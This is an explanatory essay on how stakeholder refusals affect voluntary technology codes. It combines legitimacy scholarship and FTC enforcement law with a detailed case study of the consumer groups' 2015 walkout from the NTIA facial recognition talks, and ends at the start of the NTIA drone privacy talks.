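# What happens to voluntary technology codes when key stakeholders refuse to sign

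## What a voluntary code is, what signing does, and how legitimacy is judged

A voluntary code is a written set of practices that organisations may adopt but are not legally required to sign. Governments, industry associations and standards bodies use such codes for new technologies, usually because legislation is slow, contested or absent. In the United States, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, hosted talks on codes for facial recognition and for drone privacy. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a code for general-purpose AI, the AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies, public-interest groups and others often draft such codes together in what is called a multistakeholder process. Nobody has to take part, so a party whose agreement is important may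 leave, object or decline to sign.

Much of the scholarship on voluntary codes comes from fields older than AI, chiefly factory labour and forestry. Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, trace the growth of private rules to production that spread across borders faster than national regulators could follow. The area of forest certified as sustainably managed grew from zero in 1993 to 323 million hectares by 2008, when more than fifty schemes existed side by side. The rules behind these certificates are soft law, meaning they rely on social expectation and create no legal duty of their own. A company joins by choice, but others then expect it to comply, and if it does not, it may lose its certificate or face public exposure.

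### From invitation to monitoring

A code begins with a convenor, the body that calls and hosts the talks and decides whom to invite and what they may do. In the Kimberley Process, which covers the trade in conflict diamonds, governments alone decide on the rules, while companies and civil society groups take part only in consultation rounds. The Fair Labor Association, which sets standards for working conditions, gives companies, NGOs and academics equal numbers of seats on its board. Both bodies can truthfully say that civil society takes part, but it has a vote only in the Fair Labor Association.

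The talks produce drafts until the convenor or the participants declare a text final. Organisations then decide whether to adopt it. A signatory formally adopts the code, or one or more of its chapters. An endorser publicly supports the text without necessarily taking on a duty to follow it. Advocacy groups can often only endorse a code because they don't build the technology it covers, such as drones or AI models.

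Someone then has to check compliance. Mena and Palazzo distinguish four arrangements, in which the monitor is the company itself, the initiative or one of its members, a paid audit firm, or an independent civil society or government body. They expect independent monitoring to work best and self-monitoring to work worst, because a company that checks itself can misreport without anyone finding out.

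A party can refuse at several points along this path.

| Kind of refusal | What the party does | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Walkout | Leaves the talks before the text is finished | It gives up its say over later drafts, and the others can settle the text without it |
| Dissent | Stays to the end and objects to the finished text | Its ideas may be in the text, but its approval is not behind it |
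| Declining to sign | Makes no commitment, whether or not it joined the talks | It becomes a holdout if it matters to the code's purpose |
| Partial signature | Adopts some chapters and leaves others | Coverage differs from chapter to chapter |
| Withdrawal | Leaves after signing | Coverage falls, though some earlier promises may still count |

A walkout comes while the wording is still open, so it can change the text in either direction. By the time a signatory withdraws, the wording has usually settled, so the withdrawal changes who follows the code. Silence is harder to classify, because an organisation that ignores an invitation may object to the whole exercise or may have nobody free to attend.

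### What goes missing with a company, and with a public-interest group

When a company refuses to sign a code, some of the conduct the code was meant to govern falls outside it. Coverage is the share of the relevant market or activity that falls under signatories' commitments. Mena and Palazzo define it by the number of companies a rule binds, but that count can mislead when companies differ in size. If nine of the ten firms selling a product sign, and the tenth has 40 per cent of sales, coverage is 60 per cent, although 90 per cent of the firms have signed. In their own comparison of two forestry schemes, Mena and Palazzo use area: in early 2011 the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) covered 131 million hectares and the industry-founded Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) 72 million.

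A large company's refusal can also reduce participation by more than its own share of the industry. Visible members tend to bring in their suppliers and competitors, and once enough of an industry has joined, staying out starts to look like a disadvantage. Below that level, companies have a reason to stay out, because members bear costs that their rivals avoid. Less visible firms have the most to gain from staying out because they attract less criticism.

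A public-interest group usually has no conduct for the code to govern, but its signature gives the public some evidence that the terms are fair. Most people will never read the drafts and cannot easily tell whether the companies wrote rules to suit themselves. They can give some weight to the agreement of a group that knew the subject, sat through the talks and was free to refuse. When such a group leaves, the companies are left vouching for terms that apply to themselves. The code may also lose a monitor, since independent NGOs do the checking in some schemes, including the FSC.

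A company's refusal to sign can also be evidence about whether a code is fair. Mena and Palazzo note that large corporations may push for standards too expensive for small competitors. In that case, a small firm's refusal provides such evidence even though it has a negligible effect on coverage. A public-interest group's refusal shows that an informed party found the terms unacceptable, but its reasons still matter, because nobody elected the group and its members might punish any compromise.

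### What a signature does in law

Signing a voluntary code often has no legal effect. If signatories agree to "support" or "work towards" something and no statute backs the code, a court or regulator may have very little to enforce.

A signature can also become a public promise, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break such promises. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) restates the test for deception as whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. A company that publicly says it follows a code but does not can meet that test, even if no statute requires the practices in the code.

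*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*, a legal analysis from July 2023, applied this reasoning to the pledges that seven AI companies had just made at the White House. It argues that it doesn't matter whether a promise appears in a privacy policy, a blog post or a speech. Because the FTC looks at the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, careful drafting gives a company only limited protection. The analysis concedes that vague words like "developing" and "prioritizing" give companies some leeway, but it judges some of the pledges concrete enough to act on at once, such as testing for listed risks and reporting a system's limitations to users. The states have nearly identical powers under their own consumer protection laws.

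The FTC has occasionally used industry codes in this way. In 2023 it accused the digital health company GoodRx of several deceptions, including a claim to comply with the principles of the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body. The FTC noted that those principles require consent before a company uses health information for advertising. According to *FTC Takes Action Against Digital Health Platform GoodRx*, this appears to be the first time the agency treated a breach of that code as deception under Section 5.

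In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over tracking cookies that it had told users of Apple's Safari browser it would not place. The FTC listed Google's membership of the Network Advertising Initiative, whose members must follow a code of conduct, among the company's assurances, but the penalty was for breaching an FTC order that Google had accepted the year before. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC v. Google Saga* noted that the complaint rested on that order rather than on Section 5 itself, and counted the role of the industry code among the novel features of the case.

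*FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Privacy + Security Academy, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC cannot obtain restitution or disgorgement in Section 5 cases it brings under the FTC Act's main injunction provision. A company that breaks a code for the first time therefore mostly risks an order governing its future conduct, and could owe money if it then breaks that order. Most FTC privacy cases settle, so there are few court rulings on the scope of a promise to follow a code.

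False claims of membership are simpler to prove. Privacy Shield was a former voluntary programme through which US companies could certify that they met certain standards for personal data from the EU. Pub K Group's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* describes settlements with five companies that claimed to take part. Four had applied but never finished the process. The fifth had let its certification lapse but kept the claim in its privacy policy despite warnings from the Commerce Department. The FTC also charged it with neglecting duties that still applied to data it had collected while certified. A company that leaves a code therefore has to stop advertising its membership, and some of its obligations may continue.

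This gives companies a reason to refuse. A company that doesn't sign has made no promise that could be enforced under the code, and the more concrete the commitments, the larger the advantage of not having made them. It is still accountable for its own statements. For example, the FTC's settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match concerned data sharing that the company's own privacy notice had not disclosed, and did not involve an industry code (Covington, 2026).

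The legal force of a signature under Section 5 also depends on who runs the FTC. In an earlier warning, reported in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*, the agency told AI companies to honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". Under its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, it has pulled back much of the previous administration's guidance. The policy statement on AI that it proposed in July 2026 still relies on the law against deception, but Holland & Knight (2026) read it as focusing on whether companies mislead people about what their systems are designed to do, for instance by distorting outputs to serve undisclosed objectives. Wiley's *Consumer Protection Download* (July 29, 2026) reported that the Supreme Court has allowed the President to remove FTC commissioners. The same pledge to publish test results could therefore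 carry real legal risk under one administration and hardly any under the next.

Finally, signing a code can be a way to show compliance with a statute. Under the safe harbor in COPPA, the US children's online privacy law, companies can satisfy the law's rules by following an industry programme that the FTC has approved. The EU's code for general-purpose AI also has a statute behind it. Such a law, or legal backstop, applies to signatories and holdouts alike, so a company that refuses the code loses a convenient way of showing compliance but still has to comply.

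### How scholars judge legitimacy

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, developed the terms input and output legitimacy, which he applied to the EU in *Governing in Europe* (1999) and restated in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003). He argues that people who regard a rule as legitimate feel obliged to follow it even when it goes against their interests and they could easily avoid the penalty. Voluntary codes carry few penalties, so they depend on this sense of obligation more than most laws do. Scharpf adds that the need for legitimacy rises with the stakes. By that reasoning, a code on file formats can survive a prominent refusal that would badly damage a code on identifying people by their faces.

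In his account, input legitimacy ("government by the people") comes from trust that decisions respond to what the governed want. Output legitimacy ("government for the people") comes from trust that decisions solve common problems. He accepts that the two can conflict, but denies that success in one fully makes up for failure in the other.

*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) also distinguishes two ways to handle disagreement on the input side. One is to seek the widest possible agreement among those affected, and the other is to accept the majority's preference. Refusals do much more damage under the first. If a convenor promises consensus, any important participant can make that promise false by refusing to sign, but a convenor that promises only to consult widely can keep its promise even if participants leave.

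Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), thought input and output legitimacy were incomplete because they leave out how demands are turned into policies. She called the missing part throughput legitimacy and judged it by the efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness of the process. She sees more room for trade-offs between input and output than Scharpf does, accepting that better results may offset weaker participation, or the reverse. Throughput does not work this way, because a well-run process will not persuade the public to accept a bad policy, but a biased or incompetent one casts doubt on even a good policy with wide participation.

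If she is right, a party's reason for leaving matters as much as its departure. A group that says "we lost the argument" is criticising the result, while a group that says "the companies had settled it beforehand" is criticising the process, and that criticism can hold even when the text is quite good. Schmidt also counts consultation inside the process as throughput, and outside pressure, such as protests and letter-writing campaigns, as input. A group that walks out and starts campaigning has moved from throughput to input, so leaving does not necessarily end its participation.

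Scharpf and Schmidt were not writing about codes. Scharpf treats elections as the crucial means of keeping those who govern answerable, but a code has no electorate. Mena and Palazzo therefore draw on Jürgen Habermas's deliberative idea of democracy, in which civil society organisations gather citizens' concerns and carry them into public debate. This is why a small NGO can matter so much in talks over a code. They judge input legitimacy by inclusion, procedural fairness, an orientation towards consensus, and transparency, and output legitimacy by coverage, efficacy (whether the rules fit the problem) and enforcement. Schmidt would probably count fairness and transparency as throughput legitimacy.

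They think inclusion depends on whether the affected parties take part, not on how many parties do. Their example is the EU Water Initiative, which worked on water supply in sub-Saharan Africa with plenty of European participants but too few African ones. They doubt that companies and NGOs with conflicting aims can realistically reach full consensus, and think it more useful to ask whether a disagreement is reasonable.

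Mena and Palazzo also expect the criteria to conflict, since a wider range of participants makes agreement harder and may leave the rules less effective. Kruuse, Tangbæk and colleagues describe the same potential tension in *Navigating Input and Output Legitimacy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*. The forestry comparison suggests that the conflict is not inevitable, because the FSC scored slightly higher than the SFI on participation and also covered more forest. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only two schemes, one global and one mainly American. Mena and Palazzo say little about how free-riders and non-adherent firms affect legitimacy, the question of most interest here, except that it still needs study.

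*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the audience's self-interest; moral legitimacy, which rests on the audience's judgement that what an organisation does is right; and cognitive legitimacy, which an organisation has when people find it comprehensible or take it for granted. A company deciding whether to sign a code is probably judging whether the code serves its interests, while a civil liberties group is judging whether the code is right. In the long run, a convenor hopes for cognitive legitimacy, with engineers following the code as a matter of course. A loud early refusal can prevent this by keeping the code visibly in dispute.

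Two cautions apply to all these ways of judging legitimacy. Gombert and Ruehle, in *Beyond Black and White*, criticize research on multistakeholder initiatives for confusing whether people accept a code with whether they should. A refusal to sign can change public acceptance of a code without changing its merits, and even a code that everyone signs can be a poor one. Legitimacy also comes in degrees, as Siraz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy*, although most of the literature has treated it as either present or absent.

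In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two active responses to discontent with an organisation, complaining from inside (voice) and leaving (exit). Dissenting from a code's final text is voice, and withdrawing is exit. A public walkout is both, because the group leaves and publishes its reasons. In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), Hirschman asked whether exit improves the organisation left behind. He thought that when people leave after a dispute, those who remain probably feel relieved, a "good riddance" reaction. When people leave because somewhere else is better run, the organisation they leave has more reason to reform.

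He drew this from anthropological accounts of small bands without a state, and admitted that these accounts held little direct evidence on the point. Applied to codes, the idea still predicts that a walkout by a group with nowhere else to go should make the remaining companies' work easier, while a walkout by a group that can turn to a legislature, a court or a rival code should worry them.

### Weakened, strengthened or relabelled

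These ideas reduce to a few things that one can check about any particular refusal.

A refusal weakens a code if it reduces one of the following:

- **Coverage.** Less of the relevant activity falls under the commitments than would have if the party had signed.
- **Fair representation.** An affected group no longer has a say, and nobody left in the process can plausibly speak for it.
- **Use.** Companies, buyers or regulators stop applying the text, or never start.

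A refusal to sign strengthens a code if the remaining parties can then agree on stricter terms, or if it helps bring in binding law. Voluntary texts sometimes become binding without any dispute. Denmark and Sweden, for example, required their state-owned companies to follow the reporting principles of the Global Reporting Initiative, a voluntary scheme.

Relabelling a code changes what people call it or claim for it, with little change to its text or effect. For example, a convenor may first present a code as an industry-wide standard and later describe it as the commitments of the companies that signed. There is some reason to think labels matter. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, 2026) reports two survey experiments, with 1,866 responses in all, in which perceived fit with a category predicted whether people thought an organisation proper more strongly than official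 authorisation or endorsements did. The experiments concerned organisations, so applying the result to codes is a guess. If it does apply, a key stakeholder's refusal to sign would do more harm to a text presented as a multistakeholder code than to the same text presented as an industry pledge.

Judging the legitimacy of a code that a key stakeholder refused to sign means comparing it with the realistic alternatives, which are a weaker text that the holdout would have signed or no text at all. The same text with every signature was never available, because the holdout refused it. For negotiated agreements between states, Scharpf proposed that reasonable voters can ask only that the result be better than having no agreement, and he favoured arrangements in which a willing group adopts rules for its own members. On that view, 60 per cent coverage of a demanding rule may well be better than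 full coverage of an empty one, though not when the missing 40 per cent is where the harm happens. If terms tighten after a walkout, the walkout is not necessarily the cause.

The SFI improved under outside pressure. Groups such as the Rainforest Action Network and Greenpeace attacked its lack of openness and could point to the FSC as a better scheme, the condition under which Hirschman expected reform. The SFI changed its structure, and since 2010 its standard has required public disclosure of audit results. It took about ten years to come close to the FSC.

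In the 1990s companies, NGOs, unions and universities discussed the Fair Labor Association's code of conduct but could not agree on living wages or on freedom of association in China. The unions and some of the NGOs left, and the association went ahead without them. The board that Mena and Palazzo describe has blocks of seats for companies, NGOs and academics but none for unions, whereas the comparable Ethical Trading Initiative gives unions their own block. The departures deprived the code of its most obvious source of testimony on working conditions. They may also have made the code possible, if the remaining parties could agree on terms the unions would not accept. The code could then accurately be described only as an agreement on labour standards among companies, NGOs and universities, which organised labour had declined to join.

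## Consumer groups walk out before the text is finished: the US facial recognition talks

In June 2015, every major consumer and privacy group in the US government's talks on facial recognition walked out. Trade associations finished the text without them a year later. NTIA, the agency that convened the talks, posted the drafts as they appeared, so anyone can compare the wording before and after the groups left.

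### How NTIA set up the talks

In February 2012 the Obama White House published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and urged Congress to enact it, though Congress looked unlikely to do so. NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Code of Conduct* (2015) recounts that the White House also directed the agency to convene talks on "legally enforceable codes of conduct" that would apply the bill's principles to particular kinds of business. The codes would be enforceable only in the sense that a company that adopted one and then broke it could face an FTC deception case.

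NTIA opened the meetings to the public and the press, webcast them, and let remote viewers speak by phone and answer polls. The agency moderated and posted the documents, while the participants drafted the text and had to reach agreement among themselves. In its notice for the June 2015 meeting, NTIA promised an "open, transparent, consensus-driven process" but didn't define consensus.

The procedure was good by Schmidt's tests of openness and transparency, but the incentives were poor. The White House had expected a general privacy statute to back the codes, and Congress never passed one. Consumer Watchdog, in *Privacy Advocates Quit Commerce Department Facial Recognition Talks*, called the process "doomed from the start" and said that companies had no incentive to accept meaningful protections. In most of the country, a company that rejected every proposal would end up with no rule at all,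 which suited it.

NTIA's first process, which began in mid-2012, had already produced a disappointing result, a 2013 code on how mobile apps should tell users what data they collect. Two privacy groups declined to sign on to it, according to Computerworld. The Consumer Federation of America did not support it either. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, explained that the disclosures could lead people to think that apps shared their data less widely than they did. Company support was tentative. Intuit promised to adopt the code once someone had tested it. In 2014 John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog knew of no company that had adopted it, though Computerworld reported a year later that some were doing so. A lobbyist for market researchers, who generally liked NTIA's approach, wrote in Insights Association's *New NTIA Facial Recognition Best Practices Advance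 Research and Consumer Privacy* that the process had ended "somewhat ambiguously" and that hardly anyone adopted the code.

### The dispute over consent

The facial recognition talks began on 6 February 2014. A facial recognition system measures a face and stores the measurements as a template, or faceprint, which it compares with new images. It can check a person's claimed identity, as when someone unlocks an account, or search a database to identify a stranger. Such a search works at a distance and without the person's knowledge, and people cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password.

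The sides divided mainly over whether facial recognition should be opt-in or opt-out, according to the law firm Hunton. Under an opt-in rule, a company may create a faceprint only after the person agrees, while under an opt-out rule it may do so until the person objects. The right to opt out does little for people who don't know that a shop's camera is identifying them.

By November 2014 the participants had a collection of rival proposals, which NTIA (2014) posted with footnotes showing who had proposed each clause. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) proposed that people should be able to withdraw consent at any time and to see, correct and delete their faceprints. It also wanted to bar companies from using the technology to determine someone's race, religion or age. The ACLU's text said companies must keep the data securely, while industry groups proposed "commercially reasonable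 measures". The Marketing Research Association argued that storing faces as proprietary vectors already counted as a form of encryption. After nine months the participants had not agreed on text for any of these points.

The talks turned to consent on 11 June 2015. MediaPost's *Privacy Advocates And Industry Unable To Agree On Rules For Faceprints* quotes Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who wrote afterwards that the participants had failed to agree on any scenario in which a company would need consent. The advocates' test case was a company identifying people by name as they walk down a public street, when they have never heard of it. Industry representatives would not agree that even this required permission, and the privacy groups left the meeting early.

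Industry lobbyists argued that unnecessary restrictions could prevent useful inventions. Carl Szabo, policy counsel at NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Google and Facebook, gave an example the following month. He did not want people to need written consent from friends and family before tagging them in personal photo albums (Eggerton, *NetChoice Praises NTIA Facial Recognition Effort*). That is a fair objection to requiring opt-in everywhere, but it doesn't apply to a stranger's camera in the street, and the consumer groups had been looking for any single situation in which industry would accept opt-in.

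Alvaro Bedoya, who ran the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, blamed the trade associations more than the companies. He told Computerworld that most leading companies turned on facial recognition only for customers who opted in, partly because of state laws, and that the associations had taken a position "less protective of privacy than the companies they represent". Some evidence supports this. Microsoft backed consent in a statement reported in *Push for facial recognition privacy standards hits roadblock* (Flaherty, 2015). The founder of Kairos, a facial recognition vendor, also endorsed the public-street principle and accepted opt-in for most commercial uses (Brackeen, *Our View on Facial Recognition Privacy Talks Breaking Down*).

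Bedoya's description fits other firms less well. He counted Google among the careful companies, but by March 2016 Google and Facebook faced lawsuits in Illinois over faceprints taken from online photos, International Business Times reported. The Center for Digital Democracy, which also left the talks, said that no company or trade association taking part would support opt-in (Center for Digital Democracy's *Privacy and Consumer Advocates Leave Administration’s “Multistakeholder” Negotiations on Facial Recognition*). That is hard to reconcile with the statements from Microsoft and Kairos, unless the two firms went further in public than in the meetings. One plausible explanation is that an association has to defend all its members' practices, and so tends to argue for the least restrictive ones. If so, a convenor that negotiates mainly with associations may get a weaker text than some companies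 would have accepted on their own.

### Nine signatures on a letter

The groups announced their exit on 16 June 2015, after 16 months, 11 meetings and about 40 hours of discussion by Bedoya's count. News reports referred to nine groups, but the letter published by EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) was signed by eight organisations and by Bedoya, who gave his affiliation for identification only. The organisations were EFF, the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center for Digital Democracy, the Consumer Federation of America, Common Sense Media, Consumer Action and Consumer Watchdog. The signatories were the only advocates who had taken part from start to finish. They wrote that people deserved more protection than they were likely to get from the talks, and that they hoped their departure would prompt a rethink of multistakeholder processes for privacy.

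The consumer groups could have stayed and dissented at the end, as privacy groups had done over mobile apps. In Government Executive's *Groups Boycott Administration's Facial Recognition Talk* (2015), Bedoya explained why they left. Illinois and Texas already had strong biometric laws, so he thought a weak national code would be worse than none, and he wanted advocates to work on more state laws. He also worried that the federal talks might endorse an industry code that undermined the state laws (Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Groups Back Out of Federal Talks on Face Recognition*). About one American in eight had a legal right to biometric privacy at the time, according to a researcher at Bedoya's centre quoted in The Intercept (2015). In Hirschman's terms, the groups could exit because they could pursue state laws instead.

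NTIA said it was disappointed and would continue with whoever wanted to stay. Szabo argued that the participants could still agree on plenty, such as transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing. "Consensus doesn't mean that everyone always gets everything they want," he said. Bedoya replied that without consumer groups this was an "industry" stakeholder process, so the argument over what to call the result started a year before the text was finished.

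After the advocates left, the remaining participants finished the text in three more meetings, in July 2015, March 2016 and June 2016. This is roughly what Hirschman's "good riddance" idea predicts. In *Recognizable Faces Disappear from Facial Recognition Meetings*, the law firm Mintz had found it hard to imagine much progress without the advocates.

### What happened to the wording

The talks produced no agreed draft before the walkout that could serve as a baseline for comparison. The nearest substitutes are the rival proposals of November 2014, a draft clause on retention from December 2014, and the recommendations of IBIA, the biometrics industry's trade association. IBIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Biometric Use* (2015) went to the first meeting after the walkout, but its pages are dated August 2014, so it apparently reflects what the industry was already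 offering while the consumer groups were still taking part.

NetChoice's rival draft for the same meeting, *Guidelines for the Collection and Use of Facial Recognition*, had no opt-in rule and no limit on retention. A combined draft followed in March 2016. The draft NTIA posted in May 2016 matches almost word for word the final text, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*.

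| Clause | Proposals from before the walkout | March 2016 draft | Final text, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a faceprint | ACLU: consent that the person can withdraw at any time. IBIA: "voluntary or involuntary enrollment" is something to consider when writing notices | Same as IBIA | Something to consider before using the technology |
| Notice | Center for Digital Democracy: a written explanation before any faceprint. IBIA: notice suited to the use, including a general notice where cameras only count people | Published privacy policy and notice on the premises, with counting exempt | Much the same, with a list of what the policy should cover |
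| Sharing | IBIA: no third-party access unless the company has disclosed it and the original purpose needs it, or a legal order demands it | A chance for the person to control sharing with unaffiliated third parties | The same, and companies under common ownership do not count as third parties |
| Retention | December 2014 draft: dispose of data that is no longer necessary, with the test of necessity still open | Keep only what services or other legitimate business objectives reasonably require | Disclose retention practices |
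| Access, correction and deletion | ACLU: a right to all three. IBIA: a way to request one's data and have it corrected or removed | A way to request data and correct it | Describe the process, if the company offers one |
| Outside checks | IBIA: periodic independent audits | None | None |

The walkout did not weaken the text on consent, which was already weak. IBIA's phrase about voluntary or involuntary enrolment went from its 2014 recommendations into the final version almost unchanged. The Center for Digital Democracy and the ACLU had objected to IBIA's proposals as early as June 2014, according to Next TV's *CDD, ACLU Troubled By Facial Recognition Guidelines*. The groups had won nothing on this point in sixteen months of attendance.

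The clearest weakening was in the rules on data retention. NTIA's *Stakeholder Issue No. 11(a)* (2014) set out a duty to dispose of unneeded data, although the participants still disagreed about what made data necessary. The March 2016 draft (NTIA) included a softer version under the heading of data minimisation. The Consumer Technology Association then asked for the whole section to be deleted, commenting in a marked-up copy posted by NTIA that it preferred to restrict uses of data rather than the data itself. The section was gone by May, and no restriction on use replaced it, since the "Use Limitation" section of the final text deals only with sharing.

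The access and correction clauses were cut in the same round of editing, several of them with a note that the transparency clause already covered the point. But that clause only required a company to describe its process "if" it had one, so a company with no process could comply without letting people see their data.

IBIA's version of the sharing rule restricted what companies could do, while the final one offers individuals a chance to "control" sharing without defining control. NetChoice had written "meaningful control" in 2015, but the final version dropped "meaningful". Oddly, it was the Consumer Technology Association that called "control" vague and suggested "consent to" instead, but the other drafters didn't adopt the change.

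The exclusions also grew. IBIA's recommendations left out "physical security", and the final text excludes all "security applications", which its drafters defined to include loss prevention and the detection of shoplifting and fraud. Flaherty reported that the privacy groups worried most about retailers and casinos that match visitors against photographs of suspected shoplifters or favoured customers. The final text would not cover a shop looking for shoplifters. The agenda for the last meeting before the walkout had still listed loss prevention and fraud as issues for the code to address.

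A few changes strengthened the text. The final version says companies "should" run a reasonable security programme, whereas the March draft only encouraged reasonable steps. IBIA, however, had earlier recommended encryption by name. The final version also tells companies to consider whether they might use faceprints to decide who gets a job, credit, housing or insurance.

The walkout is a less certain cause of the weakening than the order of events suggests. None of the earlier clauses was settled, and Biometric Update's *Stakeholders work towards establishing facial recognition guidelines* noted that the December 2014 meeting was not meant to fix exact wording. The trade associations might have dropped the same clauses in hard bargaining even if the consumer groups had stayed. Still, the final version is weaker on retention, deletion and audits than what the biometrics industry itself had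 proposed, and no consumer group was there to object when those provisions were dropped. The groups' presence probably did help protect such provisions, though it achieved nothing on consent.

### From a code of conduct to best practices

When NTIA announced the talks in December 2013, the goal was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". In its official notice for the July 2015 meeting, a month after the walkout, NTIA still promised a code of conduct (NTIA (2015)). The document that came out in June 2016 was a set of "best practice recommendations". IBIA had used that name in 2014, before the walkout, and it prevailed once the people who wanted a code had left.

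When the code became "recommendations", its substance changed too. The December 2014 clause on retention set out duties for "Parties to the Code of Conduct", meaning organisations that had adopted it, and NetChoice's July 2015 guidelines specified what a company had to do to be in compliance. The final text has no parties, compliance test or procedure for joining. It applies to any private person or company that handles facial template data, whether or not they have agreed to it, and leaves them to decide how to carry it out. It can have endorsers but no signatories, so "recommendations" was a more accurate name than "code".

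NTIA was also careful in describing who had agreed. Its *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* page records that participants agreed to conclude the process and that "a group of stakeholders" came to consensus on the document. Its *Agenda* (2016) for the final meeting lists NetChoice and IBIA as the presenters of the draft, followed by discussion of a "possible consensus".

The convenor accurately described the agreement as partial, but others dropped that qualification. In its endorsement, IBIA (2016) referred to the consensus of a "broad assembly of entities". The Insights Association wrote that the whole multistakeholder group had agreed to the text, and Biometric Update continued to call it a code of conduct.

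### The objections and the defence

Eight signatories issued a joint objection on the day the text was finished. They included Bedoya, five of the groups that had left, and two organisations that had not signed the 2015 letter, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and U.S. PIRG. The statement, reproduced in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), criticises the provisions one by one. Companies are only "encouraged" to "consider" matters such as involuntary enrolment, with no guidance on how to weigh them. The code does not encourage them to ask for consent or offer deletion. A company that uses the technology to market to groups of young children has no reason to follow even the weak principles. These criticisms of the wording are accurate. The claim that commercial interests "dominated" the process is harder to check, though it is consistent with who wrote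 the drafts.

Trade associations praised the result. Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices* reported that the Software & Information Industry Association expected it to advance privacy and accountability, and that the Interactive Advertising Bureau thanked NTIA for 28 months of learning from a broad set of stakeholders. Szabo, in *Statement of Carl Szabo, Senior Policy Counsel, NetChoice*, said the day proved that "stakeholders from different worlds with diverse priorities" could write guidelines together. By then the consumer groups had left, and the remaining participants came from different industries. Szabo had made a better argument in the week of the walkout, when he said he hoped everyone could agree that a code would improve privacy whoever wrote it. Where no law applied, a notice on a shop door was better than no notice, but his argument assumes that companies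 follow the code and that the code does not weaken stronger state laws.

The defenders also argued that the groups had given up their influence by walking out. In 2015, Brackeen regretted that the advocates could not argue for change at meetings they didn't attend, and warned that any later agreement might lack the checks they had provided. The fate of the data minimisation section supports his argument. NTIA made the point more mildly in 2016, when it thanked those who had "remained engaged" and repeated that such processes work best when everyone takes part.

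If some of the consumer groups had stayed, NTIA could have presented the text as an agreement between industry and at least part of the consumer movement, with a few dissenters. It could not do so because they all left together. The groups also wrote that the result "helps to make the case" for legislation.

NetChoice said publicly that it hoped the consumer groups would return, but Michelle De Mooy of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in an interview with Roberts (2016), in *Tech Industry’s Facial Recognition Plan Bashed by Privacy Groups*, that the working group had made no effort to bring them back. Both statements can be true, since it is easy to invite people back without changing the terms that drove them away.

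### After June 2016

None of the statements that NTIA published with the text came from an individual company. The supporters were trade associations, which cannot adopt a practice on behalf of their members. The Marketing Research Association urged researchers to follow the recommendations when they identify specific people, but it also welcomed the text's exemption for most of what researchers do.

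The document gave regulators and courts very little to enforce. A company that claimed to follow it would mostly have promised to consider certain factors and disclose its own policies. Only the security clause is firm enough to support much of an FTC case. The Future of Privacy Forum (2018), a think tank, later published its own facial recognition principles and cited the 2012 White House framework. This suggests that the 2016 recommendations had not become the standard reference even among people sympathetic to voluntary rules.

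The rules with real consequences came from the states. Illinois has required companies since 2008 to notify people and get their permission before collecting faceprints, and users there sued Facebook in 2015 over its photo-tagging feature. In May 2016, a few weeks before the talks ended, the tech industry quietly pushed to revoke the law but failed. The recommendations that trade associations endorsed the following month would have let Facebook keep creating faceprints without asking anyone, but under the Illinois law it settled the users' lawsuit for $650 million, in a deal that a federal judge approved in 2021.

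## Some groups sign and others refuse: the US drone privacy practices

On 3 August 2015, seven weeks after the consumer groups left the facial recognition talks, NTIA held its first meeting on drone privacy. At least three of the groups that had walked out took part and stayed to the end. Among them, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) helped write the text and endorsed it, while the ACLU and EFF refused to endorse it.

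### From rival drafts to one text

The talks began with a memorandum President Obama issued on 15 February 2015. According to NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process*, it called for industry, civil society and academics to develop "best practices" on privacy, accountability and transparency for commercial and private drones. Nobody promised an enforceable code this time, so the argument over the name was about whether the practices deserved to be called "best".

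In April 2015, before the talks started, the Center for Digital Democracy told NTIA that the agency had a "major conflict of interest" because its parent, the Commerce Department, exists mainly to promote American business. The center wanted the FTC to take over (Eggerton, in *CDD Tells NTIA to Bow Out of Drone Privacy*).

CDT and NetChoice each brought a draft of the drone privacy practices to the September 2015 meeting. In October the law firm Hogan Lovells marked up CDT's draft. By November the firm had its own version, and CDT compared the two point by point. The News Media Coalition, which represents broadcasters, newspapers and news agencies, submitted comments in November and a full alternative draft in February 2016. Access Now, an international digital rights group, had wanted to use CDT's draft as the basis for negotiation because it considered the draft a strong model.

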